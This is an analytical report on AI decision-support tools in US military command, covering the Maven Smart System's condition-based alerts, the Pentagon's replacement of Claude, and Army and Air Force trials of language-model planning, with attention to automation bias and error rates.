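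The tasks also had correct answers, unlike many command decisions. Pfaff notes that a plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed despite bad reasoning. Wargames in which officers plan with AI, such as those at the Army War College, are closer to real command decisions.

The aircraft and chatbot experiments also do not test whether people miss a problem when the system fails to flag it. Participants always knew that there was a question to answer, so they could not commit this kind of error, known as an error of omission. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related danger, which is that AI can remove options before the commander sees them. In ordinary automation bias, the commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. Comparing the options more carefully can correct that bias, but it cannot recover an option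 the system has already removed.

A headquarters could measure part of its over-reliance on decision-support software by adapting Shaw and Nave's method. During an exercise, the organisers would secretly plant wrong recommendations among the right ones and record the staff's judgement before and after each. They would also need to withhold a few warnings that the software should have given, and see whether anyone noticed.

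## Maven at US European Command: automated checks on the conditions for decisions

US European Command directs American forces in Europe. It is one of eleven combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a specialised field. By April 2025 its staff had moved their decision support matrix from PowerPoint slides into the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The software checks the matrix's conditions against live data. Watch officers monitor events for the headquarters around the clock. Unlike the volunteers in the aircraft and chatbot experiments, they may depend on the software to learn that a question has come up.

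### Feeds, map, workflows and language models

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to drone footage. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main industry partner. A think-tank explainer, CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, describes the current system, which takes in drone video, radar, intercepted signals, documents and other data. At US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, the system drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision software draws yellow boxes around possible targets, and all users share one live map. Operators can use workflows built into the map to pick a target, compare the distance, fuel and time for each weapon that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. Analysts can use language models to question the data in ordinary language, search documents and build their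 own assistants.

Maven has spread quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) describes a contract that covered five combatant commands. By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). It had about 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it has since reached roughly 80,000, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The deputy defence secretary has ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it stable long-term funding. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is now extending it to logistics, readiness and budgets. NATO (2026) announced that its own version had reached full technical operational capability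 on 22 June.

### One row, from data to alert

Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse (2025), who all served at European Command, describe how it changed in *Modernizing Military Decision-Making*. Ten months earlier, staff officers had tracked the location, readiness and supplies of units by hand in PowerPoint. The command now combines more than 150 live data sources, and the digital matrix links them to decision points. In one of their scenarios, enemy forces mass on an ally's border while the commander considers when to send units such as the 82nd Airborne Division.

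A row for sending a brigade might look like this, with invented figures:

| Condition | What the software reads | Threshold | Reading at 4 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF the enemy is massing | Armoured vehicles within 50 km of the border, from satellite images | 600 or more | 640, ten minutes old |
| AND it is preparing to cross the river | Bridging vehicles near the river | 12 or more | 14, two hours old |
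| AND the brigade is ready | Share of its vehicles in working order | 85% or more | 88%, six hours old |
| AND the ally's airfield can receive it | Runway status | Open | Open, one hour old |
| THEN | Alert the watch officer: decide whether to send the brigade | | |

At two in the morning, the satellite count is 560 and three of the four conditions hold, so the software sends no alert. At four, a new image raises the count to 640. The software compares each reading with its threshold, finds that all four conditions hold, and alerts the watch officer. The officer opens the row, sees which reading changed, asks the intelligence desk to check the count, and wakes the commander. The software checks only the conditions that officers wrote down and, unlike Deep Green, makes no forecasts.

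Suppose the brigade's last readiness report is five days old and shows 80 per cent. Mechanics have since repaired enough vehicles to reach 88 per cent, but nobody has sent a new report, so the third condition fails and the watch officer gets no alert. If the old report instead shows 88 per cent and the brigade has since lent its vehicles to another unit, the alert goes off and the commander may order a move that the brigade cannot make.

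The second condition uses bridging vehicles as a proxy for an intention to cross, a different weakness that fresh data would not fix. An annual river-crossing exercise would meet the condition without any attack. An enemy that planned to seize the existing bridges by helicopter would never meet it. An enemy that had guessed the threshold could park eleven vehicles in the open and hide the rest.

Because the conditions are joined by "and", one wrong reading is enough to prevent an alert. If each of the four readings is right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the alert will come in only 81 per cent of the cases in which it should. Quinn and colleagues write that committing a reserve force can entail hundreds of interdependent conditions. With 200 conditions, each read correctly 99 per cent of the time, the alert would come in about 13 per cent of cases on the same assumption.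 No sensible staff would tie 200 conditions to a single alert, but making a matrix more thorough can make it more likely to miss cases in which it should give one.

Two simple changes would help. The software can mark a reading as "unknown" once the reading is too old, instead of treating it as a yes or a no. It can also send a lower-level notice when three of the four conditions hold. In the example, that notice would catch nearly 99 per cent of real cases instead of 81, and it would have reached the watch officer at two o'clock. It would also cause more false alarms, because three of the four conditions may hold on many ordinary days.

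NATO's Maven seems to use simpler triggers. 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Times, gives the example of an alarm that goes off if Russia moves elite airborne units closer to the Baltic states. A single condition like this is easy to check, but it could cause a false alarm during an exercise and would miss an attack that began without paratroopers.

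### What a headquarters doesn't know about itself

The readiness figure in the third row is the most likely to be out of date. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, find that the US military has become much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of its own units in near real time, but has made little progress with routine information such as ammunition stocks, available trucks and drivers, or pilots' qualifications. Units keep this information in their own spreadsheets and slides, and are often reluctant to share it. Major General Patrick Ellis (2025), writing about the Army's separate command software in *How the Army Is Putting the Commander Back in Command and Control*, also mentions platoon sergeants' green notebooks and pieces of cardboard.

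Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine two tools that the military could build. The first would keep artillery supplied with ammunition. At present, planners forecast how much the guns will need, collect status reports from every unit, write an order and arrange the transport. Maven already holds the planned targets and could use them to forecast demand. But the status reports are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate. Unless the Army also improved the reports, which it is trying to do, software that drafted the ammunition order from them would produce a wrong order faster.

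The second tool would speed up the planning of air strikes, which takes 72 hours. Staffs choose and rank targets, match them to weapons, match the weapons to aircraft, find crews and tankers, and write the orders. Much of this happens in spreadsheets, and a planner with an old copy may still be working on a target that a colleague has since moved to the no-strike list. One shared list would remove that danger, although everybody would then be working from any mistake in it. The list of targets closes 36 hours before the strikes, because a late addition forces changes throughout the plan. The scheduling step takes 12 to 18 hours, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could cut it to a few, much as parcel companies use it to schedule deliveries.

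The parcel comparison is fair for scheduling, but a parcel company is responsible only for getting the package to the address the customer gives. A bomb that hits its assigned target satisfies a measure of performance but may do nothing for the campaign. A command would find this out at the first step, when it sets objectives, or at the last, when it assesses the results. The study leaves the first step for a later paper and omits the last because Maven and other tools already support it. Its proposals would therefore help a headquarters carry out a plan faster, but would not help it notice sooner that the plan is bad.

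Older Palantir software helped with that kind of question. Drew Cukor, who later founded Project Maven, brought it to Afghanistan in 2011. It combined records from different sources and, according to an article in Lawfare, showed that American forces had raided a single location at least 20 times. Users could see this without any threshold being crossed. Because they were looking at past raids instead of the next target, they could ask what the earlier raids had achieved.

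### What worked in April 2025, and what came later

Near the start of their article, Quinn and colleagues write that European Command has embedded AI in its decision-making, including autonomous agents that streamline actions decided in advance. When they come to describe these functions, they switch to what AI "can" and "should" do. Sorted by the wording of the detailed passages, their account looks like this:

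| Function | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| More than 150 live data sources in one system | Working |
| Matrix that links live conditions to decision points | Working |
| Reports that staff used to compile by hand | Partly working |
| AI that writes and tests several courses of action | Proposed |
| Agents that watch the plan's facts and assumptions and alert officers | Proposed |
| Software that issues follow-on orders once the commander approves | Proposed |

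The agents would matter most for learning. The matrix supports single-loop learning, because it shows a commander when to take a step already in the plan. By reporting that an assumption had failed, an agent could lead the staff to question the plan itself. But it could monitor only the assumptions that somebody had written down, and it could check whether an ally's border is open much more easily than whether the enemy still fears retaliation.

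There is little public evidence that such agents are in use. *SETAF-AF public affairs experiment with emerging technology to shape the information environment* (Chase, 2025) reports that the Army's task force for southern Europe and Africa uses Maven for near real-time alerts, but these go to its public affairs office. In an April 2026 challenge statement, NATO (2026) was still asking companies for AI tools to deal with plans that lose their relevance when events depart from the initial assumptions, even though its operational headquarters already had Maven. That headquarters and European Command are separate organisations, but the same American general leads both, so it would be odd if European Command had solved the problem while NATO was still looking for a solution.

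According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Maven already automates a narrower kind of order. Once a person approves a strike, it sends the target and the order to an artillery unit. Automatically changing the tasks of whole formations would be a bigger step, and a mistaken approval would reach many units before anyone questioned it. In 2003, an ordinary order to a Patriot crew did serious damage when a machine completed it.

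*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official did not answer directly when asked in August whether all the combatant commands could use Maven's latest tools. Other sources said the department had disclosed very little to show progress beyond fragmented deployments. European Command may have agents it keeps secret. The matrix is still the only part publicly known to be working, and nobody has published how often its alerts are right or how often it fails to issue one when it should.

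### Twenty people instead of two thousand

According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

Others have extended the claim as they repeated it. In an article about the much broader decisions of a theatre headquarters, Quinn and colleagues cite it as proof that technology can raise efficiency "without sacrificing" effectiveness. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the achievement to 2022 and use "20 do the work of 2,000" as the standard for ammunition supply and air planning. The Ukrainian summary applies the same ratio to NATO's analysts.

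There is no good reason to doubt that Maven saves a great deal of labour, and even a gain much smaller than a hundredfold would be impressive. But the comparison is between an exercise and a war two decades earlier, so it includes the effect of other improvements in sensors, networks and weapons since then. It also counts the people in the cell but not the engineers elsewhere who keep the data flowing. European Command had to hire data engineers from the contractor Booz Allen for that work. Above all, staff numbers and speed are measures of performance, which do not show whether the decisions were good. A better test would check how many targets were correctly identified, how many civilians were nearby, and whether the strikes brought the objective closer.

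European Command's own estimate is much more modest. Quinn and colleagues write that automating reports could save hundreds of hours of staff work a week. Even 800 hours a week is the work of only 20 people working 40 hours each, and the headquarters may employ a few thousand.

Saved time can still improve decisions if staff spend it on thinking. Cukor told an interviewer that before such software, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If gathering now took only half their time, they could analyse sixteen times as much as before, or check each case far more carefully. A command can also use the time to cut staff or process more targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that commands may face pressure to do this, because leaders who see the machine work quickly may underestimate how long human judgements take.

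### "Accept, accept, accept"

Reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, suggests that the military used much of the time saved to process more targets. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she puts Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. If each member of a 20-person cell spent a twelve-hour shift only reviewing those 5,000 targets, each target would get less than three minutes of one person's time.

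Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but came round to the system. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is one man's experience, and it does not prove that he accepted bad targets. But without knowing the basis for the recommendations, he could not have told good ones from bad, and his superiors could not have done so from his clicks. The change in his attitude also fits the research on reliable automation.

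Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that officers may stop double-checking because they believe the software "already cross-checks everything". Confidence scores offer limited protection because classifiers can assign high scores to wrong answers.

A separate report by CSET, the Georgetown centre that compared Patriot and Aegis, groups the limits of such systems under scope, data and human judgement. All three apply to the row about the brigade. The limit on scope is that predictions about people differ from predictions based on physical laws, so software can calculate when the brigade will land, but no amount of data will settle whether the enemy means to attack. Deception and the placement of sensors can skew the data a commander sees, and wars are too rare to provide many examples to learn from. Human judgement can suffer because a language model may produce a false justification for a wrong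 answer, and because a headquarters that finds its software easy to use may rush a decision or assign too few people to it.

CSET recommends that commanders specify when and where staff may use a system, that operators pass an examination before using it in lethal operations, and that units renew their certification regularly. It also recommends that an officer in each unit record errors. Recording errors would help most with learning, provided that the officer also looks for alerts the system should have raised but didn't. The Army's training is at an earlier stage. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, from the U.S. Army, describes plans in early 2026 for a standard eight-hour operator course, and quotes the training lead as saying that the Army is fielding Maven "so fast" that instruction has to catch up. Eight hours may be enough to learn how to operate the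 system, but the Patriot crews' record suggests that operators need longer to learn when to doubt what it shows them.

### Taking Claude out of Maven

Until 2026 the language model inside Maven was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, the first leading AI developer to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Early that year the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to stop using Anthropic's products within six months.

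In March the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, predicted that Anthropic's exit would cause little disruption, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit*. Michael also conceded that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". People closer to the work were less confident. They told Reuters that many of Maven's prompts and workflows had been built with Anthropic's coding tool (*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, carried by Military Times, 2026). One official said some staff had gone back to querying data by hand in Excel. The head of a contracting firm said certifying a replacement system would take 12 to 18 months.

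Breaking Defense (2026) found from internal memos that the deadline slipped from 27 August to 2 September and then further. In October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude. Several people told the BBC that staff were still using it the week before, including for operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Lauren Kahn, one of the researchers behind the aircraft experiments, said the delay showed that such tools are "not just plug and play".

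Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, maintained that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar has an obvious interest in saying so, but the delay does not prove him wrong. Some users were deliberately slow to switch because they preferred Claude or expected the dispute to end. The Pentagon also finished in a little over seven months, well short of the contractor's estimate. The episode is good evidence that a command cannot change its language model in a week, but weaker evidence that it is locked into its current one.

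The harm to learning is harder to see. An analyst who has used one model for a year has some sense of when it goes wrong, and much of that knowledge becomes useless when the model is replaced. One contractor told Reuters that xAI's Grok, a rival to Claude, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicted that retraining people would take much longer than replacing the software. A headquarters can limit the loss by keeping a file of past questions with known answers and testing every new model on them before relying on it. The decision support matrix is less exposed because comparing 640 with 600 does not require a language model, whereas the proposed agents probably would.

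Palantir would be much harder to replace than Claude was. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a conference that Maven had taken over from "six, eight, ten" older systems, Defense One reports. Moving data between those systems was slow, but officers could also check information in more than one place. European governments worry more about control. ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* warns that shared standards built on American software would make allies dependent on the United States. France has developed an alternative called Arcadia, which it planned to test in a NATO exercise in June 2026 (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*). Poland chose Maven in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

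Colonel Arnel David, the officer in charge of introducing Maven at NATO, says in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* that generals and admirals understand the new tools but that many mid-ranking officers would rather "stick with the PowerPoint", which he calls dangerous. He is probably right for most purposes, since a saved slide doesn't update as conditions change. But an officer who still telephones the brigade to ask how many vehicles are working has a figure that did not come from Maven, and may be the only person in the building who can tell if the readiness feed has been stuck for five days.

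## Trials in which officers planned with AI

When an alert shows that a plan is failing, Maven's decision support matrix leaves it to the staff to propose a change. Since 2024 the US Army and Air Force have reported trials of language models and other AI tools that can draft a new plan in seconds. The trials have produced plenty of evidence about how quickly the tools plan and some about how often the plans would work, but very little about whether officers can recognise one that would fail.

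### How a language model writes a plan

A language model writes a plan a fragment at a time, choosing each fragment to fit the text before it. The staff supplies the opening text: the order, a description of the ground, lists of friendly and enemy units, and the limits that the plan must respect. For the supply road, a model might propose sweeping the road twice a day and opening the mountain track as a reserve route. If the track is 120 kilometres long and the engineers can sweep 200 kilometres a day, this plan exceeds their capacity, because two sweeps of the 80-kilometre road and one of the track add up to 280 kilometres. A spreadsheet would catch this mistake, but a model can write the plan without doing the sum because reserve routes are common in the plans it learned from.

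In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested the method at the US Army Research Laboratory with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. The mission was to take 16 friendly units across a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The prompt contained the bridges' coordinates, every unit's position and short excerpts from Army doctrine on types of attack and defence. It also limited the model to two commands: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. The model had to give every friendly unit one command and explain why the plan was feasible.

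The program then drew the plan on a map, a person corrected it in ordinary language, and the model wrote a new plan after each correction. The first correction was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second was to send only the scouts to one of the bridges and split most of the remaining units into two groups to attack the enemy's artillery. Goecks and Waytowich ran the plans in an adapted version of StarCraft II, a computer strategy game. They tested five plans for each version of the system and ran each plan ten times.

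The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert on average. Even without corrections, the version that worked from text alone did better on average than earlier AI methods, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the expert or the other methods. The scores only partly reflected these losses, because a unit earned 10 points for crossing a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost 10 if it was destroyed. A unit that crossed, destroyed one enemy and was then destroyed itself therefore finished 10 points ahead of a unit that stayed behind.

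Goecks and Waytowich think the losses may have been higher because COA-GPT gave its orders once, at the start, while the expert kept giving orders throughout. If so, the close result is impressive for a plan that nobody could adjust, but the test did not cover changing a plan during a battle. The enemy was also easy to plan against, since the game's software kept most of its units in fixed defensive positions. The two corrections were the same for every plan, so they showed that the model could follow instructions, but not that an officer would have found the weakness in a particular plan.

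The laboratory hoped for software that would do more than draft plans. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes software that keeps recalculating how a plan is likely to turn out. In its fictional example, a major comes under rocket attack, and the software warns that the current plan has become a poor one and ranks three alternatives by expected success. The aim is the same as Deep Green's, but the software generates the options in a new way. The paper presents this as a vision and does not report a test of it.

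### "The machine said it was okay"

On 18 July 2025, officers on a staff course at the US Army War College played a wargame set in the Pacific. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team that had access to Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of their experience with earlier games, the organisers discouraged the team from using Donovan at the start. The team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules permitted.

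The plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources. Thirty minutes into play, the officers realised they could not carry it out. One of them still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because it delayed changing the plan. They interpret this as anchoring, in which an early idea pulls later judgements towards it.

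Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. The team found the flaw by itself, and only one officer is on record as defending the plan. People also cling to first plans that a colleague wrote, and the article doesn't compare this team with one that started from a colleague's plan. Still, Wilcox and Metcalf's interpretation is plausible, because volunteers in controlled experiments also followed a chatbot's plausible wrong answers.

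Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think a problem through before they consult a model. Delaying access to the software, as the organisers did, may not be enough if the team still has no plan of its own when it gets access. A brigade staff described by the Modern War Institute took the safer approach of planning first. Its lead planner explained a defensive operation aloud for twenty minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. An AI tool then turned the transcript into a draft order within half an hour. The officers already knew what the order should contain, so they could spot a sentence that did not match their plan, although using the tool this way would not have shown them whether the plan was good.

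Other designs leave more of the thinking to AI. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a set of AI agents in which one prepares the intelligence picture from the order, its intelligence annex and doctrine. Another combines the agents' work into a timeline and a mission statement, and proposes criteria for comparing courses of action. If the intelligence agent overlooks the condition of a bridge, the criteria will probably omit it too, and a plan that depends on the bridge could score well.

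### A missing fuel supply

A game at the Army's Command and General Staff College on 12 November 2025 went better. Thirty-two officers in two groups spent three days developing courses of action for a war in the Pacific, then used a language model to play them out. The groups entered each unit's task, purpose and position in a fixed-format spreadsheet. The model returned 800 to 1,200 words on the results, with tables of losses, supplies and new positions.

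In the sixth turn the model identified a fuel shortage at a staging base that the officers planning supplies had not noticed. The officers also used tables of missile effectiveness to correct the model's loss estimates when these were too optimistic, and raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated the size of missile salvos. Planners hope that staff and software will catch each other's errors in this way.

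*AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) is an enthusiastic account by instructors and students who took part. They report that AI-assisted players identified 40 per cent more risks and branches than groups working by hand, but they don't explain how they counted. They also report a fivefold gain in throughput, because the two AI-assisted groups completed nine turns "in total" in under three hours, while groups working by hand completed one or two. If nine is the sum for both groups, each completed four or five turns, and the gain is closer to threefold.

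The model decided the outcome of each battle. The officers checked each result in a huddle of 60 to 90 seconds and changed it when it seemed wrong to them. Reading 1,000 words takes about four minutes at an ordinary speed, so they must have read the text beforehand, divided it up or skimmed it. Nobody knows how many errors they missed, because the game had no answer key.

Preparation probably explains much of the difference from the War College game. The officers had two hours of training in how to question and override the model. Its designers had also given it a grid for locating units and tables for calculating missile hits. Earlier versions without such aids had lost track of the game or favoured the American side.

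### The Air Force's planning sprints

The US Air Force has run larger trials and published more numbers. It calls them Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and the Air Force's own programmers spend two weeks building tools for one part of a battle manager's job, which is to direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. After the first sprint, in April 2025, the Air Force reported that planning was seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made. Seven teams of developers took part in each of the next two:

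| | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the best available weapon for a target | Work out a full course of action, with supporting aircraft, fuel and timing |
| People working alone | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Software | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under one minute |
| Viable options from people | No figure | 48% |
| Viable options from software | About 70% for one team | 97% for the best team |

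The Air Force's accounts of DASH 2 seem to conflict. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director, said the software made errors about as often as people did. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that Major General Robert Claude said later in September that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both accounts can be true if the people also produced many options that would not have worked. Ohlund added that fixing a single algorithm would have raised one team's share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90.

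The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of software that recommends a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering that the sky is cloudy. An officer who knows the weapon would catch this, but the option would otherwise look normal. Generating more options doesn't necessarily help, because software that ignores cloud will make the same mistake in every option that uses an infrared weapon.

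Officers also could not have checked all the options. Two of the teams' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. With three minutes per problem, an officer who spent 30 seconds on each option could have examined six of the 300, so the officer's choice depended almost entirely on how well the software ranked them. The Air Force has not published an error rate for the highest-ranked options.

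*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account by Henley, reports the most striking result, the 97 and 48 per cent from DASH 3. Several things besides better software may explain why this sounds so much more positive than Claude's remarks. The task was different, and 97 per cent was the best team's result, whereas Claude was describing the output in general. That team had also reorganised the spreadsheets and written guidance by hand so that its software could read them. The organisers introduced weather only by announcing its effects, such as a closed airfield, so the result is weak evidence that the software would now avoid an error like the infrared one. The Air Force judged the plans itself and has not said how it scored them, and it is unclear whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

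The human score also needs careful interpretation. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately put the American, Canadian and British participants under stress and outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems included a drifting warship and a strange electronic signal. They had about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand and often forgot the details. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* has a stronger human baseline, because it compares an AI agent's cyber defence plans with those of 17 expert teams that had received the same order.

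Even so, a gap of 49 percentage points is hard to dismiss, and officers in real wars also face problems outside their training. But an officer who knows too little about electronic warfare to write a plan can't judge one either. A sergeant in DASH 2 said he would automatically have sent a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, when a satellite might have done it without risking a crew. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. The software could improve his plan, but he would have had trouble noticing if it had chosen the wrong satellite.

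The published results do not include how many of the bad options the participants rejected, so they do not show whether participants could tell good options from bad ones. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, was sceptical at first but came to trust the software because some of its plans were "about 80% solutions". Her trust may have been justified, but to judge that, the organisers would need to know whether she trusted the best team's tool more than the worst team's.

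Two rounds followed in 2026. In May, the Air Force linked three tools. The first identified possible actions against a target, the second matched weapons to those actions and the third completed the plan. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, a captain says that his team could finish five or six tasks in the time that one had taken a week earlier. Some of that gain may have come from a week's practice. Linking tools also compounds their errors. If each tool is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73 per cent of the time.

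Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the May data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). The Air Force has reported faster decisions from both 2026 rounds but not what share of the plans were viable. Henley says in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the July round showed participants live measurements of how each run was going, and that future experiments will use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These problems will be more realistic, but judges will find it harder to agree on which plans are viable. Letting a human opponent try to defeat the plans would help them decide.

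### Can a model plan for something new?

Wilcox and Metcalf think that some of the trouble comes from how generative AI works, rather than from any one tool. They argue that it works by induction, predicting from past examples, whereas command in war requires abduction, which they define as inference about a problem that has no precedent. They cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who found no meaningful pattern in command decisions since the Korean War. If no pattern exists, a machine that depends on patterns cannot find the answer. In their view, running many simulations would not solve the problem, because the simulations depend on the same data.

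In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) makes the related argument that, in intelligence work, predictions based on an enemy's past behaviour cannot show when that enemy will do something unconventional. His examples include Germany's mobile offensives from 1939 and Ukraine's fierce resistance in 2022. Both surprised many experienced people, though, so they show how hard war is to predict rather than a weakness peculiar to machines.

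Wilcox and Metcalf draw their own evidence from an exercise on 1 July 2025, in which officers training as Army strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The officers' final proposal was far less aggressive than the first recommendation from Donovan, the AI system, so in this case they did not simply anchor on its advice. But neither the officers' papers nor Donovan's responses mentioned Taiwan. The lead facilitator remarked that students had been leaving Taiwan out since it faded from the news.

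This is a serious omission but a poor example of an unprecedented situation. China's claim to Taiwan is decades old and almost certainly appeared many times in GPT-4o's training data, which included a large share of the internet, yet GPT-4o did not mention it. The students also failed to raise it, and the facilitator noticed the gap by comparing their work with that of earlier classes, which is induction. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that no amount of prompting can produce an insight that a model lacks, but they do not report that anyone asked Donovan what the proposals had left out.

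Later results also undermine the claim that models are incapable of novelty by design. By late 2026, AI models had proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades, and they could not have copied those proofs from their training data. Learning from the past evidently does not restrict a model to repeating it. Generals learn from the past too, and if command decisions have no pattern, experience should be of little use to them either.

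A model's success in mathematics is limited evidence that its untested ideas about an enemy are good. A mathematician or a program can check a proof line by line, so a model can try thousands of ideas and discard the failures. A headquarters usually gets to carry out a plan once, against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and may not learn why the plan failed. None of the trials described here directly checked whether a model's untested ideas about an enemy are good, for example by having the enemy use a tactic invented after the model's training ended.

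Many of the faults that officers saw in 2025 had simpler causes. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) report in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that in a game that May, when GPT-4o was a year old, Donovan guessed movement times instead of calculating them, could not reason about geography and remembered little of earlier exchanges. These faults remained because the military's contract for Donovan did not pay for further development.

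| Problem | Kind of limit | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses movement times | 2025 tool | Have the model run a calculator |
| Misjudges distances and terrain | 2025 tool | Connect it to mapping software |
| Forgets earlier turns | 2025 tool | Store the state of the game in a file |
| Ignores limited resources | Tool and staff procedure | Check every plan against current stocks |
| Omits an important issue such as Taiwan | Tool and staff procedure | Ask separately what the plan leaves out |
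| Does not know what the enemy has secretly decided | In principle, for people too | Collect intelligence and keep a reserve |

Models in late 2026 can routinely use calculators, maps and files, so a command that still has the first three problems has probably bought or connected its software badly. The fifth problem could become a strength, because a language model, unlike Deep Green's simulator, can suggest a drone attack that nobody on the staff thought of. The staff would still have to decide which suggestions to prepare for, since a brigade with one reserve battalion cannot prepare for them all.

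## Using AI to collect and apply lessons: Mick Ryan's proposal and early tools

In the 2025 planning trials, officers discovered that an AI tool could write a plan that ignored a force's limited resources. Another staff will benefit only if somebody records that discovery and somebody else finds the record and changes a procedure. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, thinks AI could help with each of these steps. In his 2025 speech *Adaptation for a New Geopolitical Era*, he proposes algorithms that support learning at every level, from a soldier in the field to a government deciding how large an army it needs. He presents the idea as a hypothesis and does not report a trial.

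### Five elements and one lesson from the road

Ryan's proposal has five elements: a culture that accepts failure, tools for every level, knowledge of where data is held, measures of effectiveness that evolve, and reformed processes. A hypothetical lesson from the supply road shows what each involves.

The enemy lays mines in mid-morning, after the dawn sweep. To find them, an engineer corporal fixes a heat-sensing camera to a small drone, because freshly dug earth warms at a different rate from the road around it. The corporal misses a mine in the first trial, and it wrecks a truck, but finds four in the second. The corporal will report both trials only if the brigade's culture allows it. Ryan wants commanders to say in advance which failures they will accept and which they will not tolerate, such as unnecessary civilian deaths.

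Ryan doubts that one tool could suit everybody, and suggests a "virtual arms room" of algorithms, with different tools for different levels of the army. For example, a corporal at the roadside could dictate a report into a phone, since a tool used there has to work for somebody tired, hungry and short of time. Software at brigade headquarters could then group the report with similar ones, and a different program at army headquarters could help to work out how many cameras to buy.

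To learn whether the camera works, an analyst has to match the engineers' sweeping log with records of mine strikes and truck journeys. Other units may hold those records in different formats and at different classification levels. If the strike records omit the time, software cannot determine whether the enemy laid a mine before or after the sweep. Ryan proposes that soldiers check their data every morning, when they clean their weapons.

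The number of cameras issued is a measure of performance. Mine strikes per 1,000 truck journeys is a better guide. Suppose that rate falls from ten to four, and the enemy then digs dozens of empty holes, which the cameras also detect. The strike rate stays at four, but each sweep takes three hours longer and fewer trucks get through. The brigade also needs to count truckloads delivered, which is why Ryan wants the measures to evolve.

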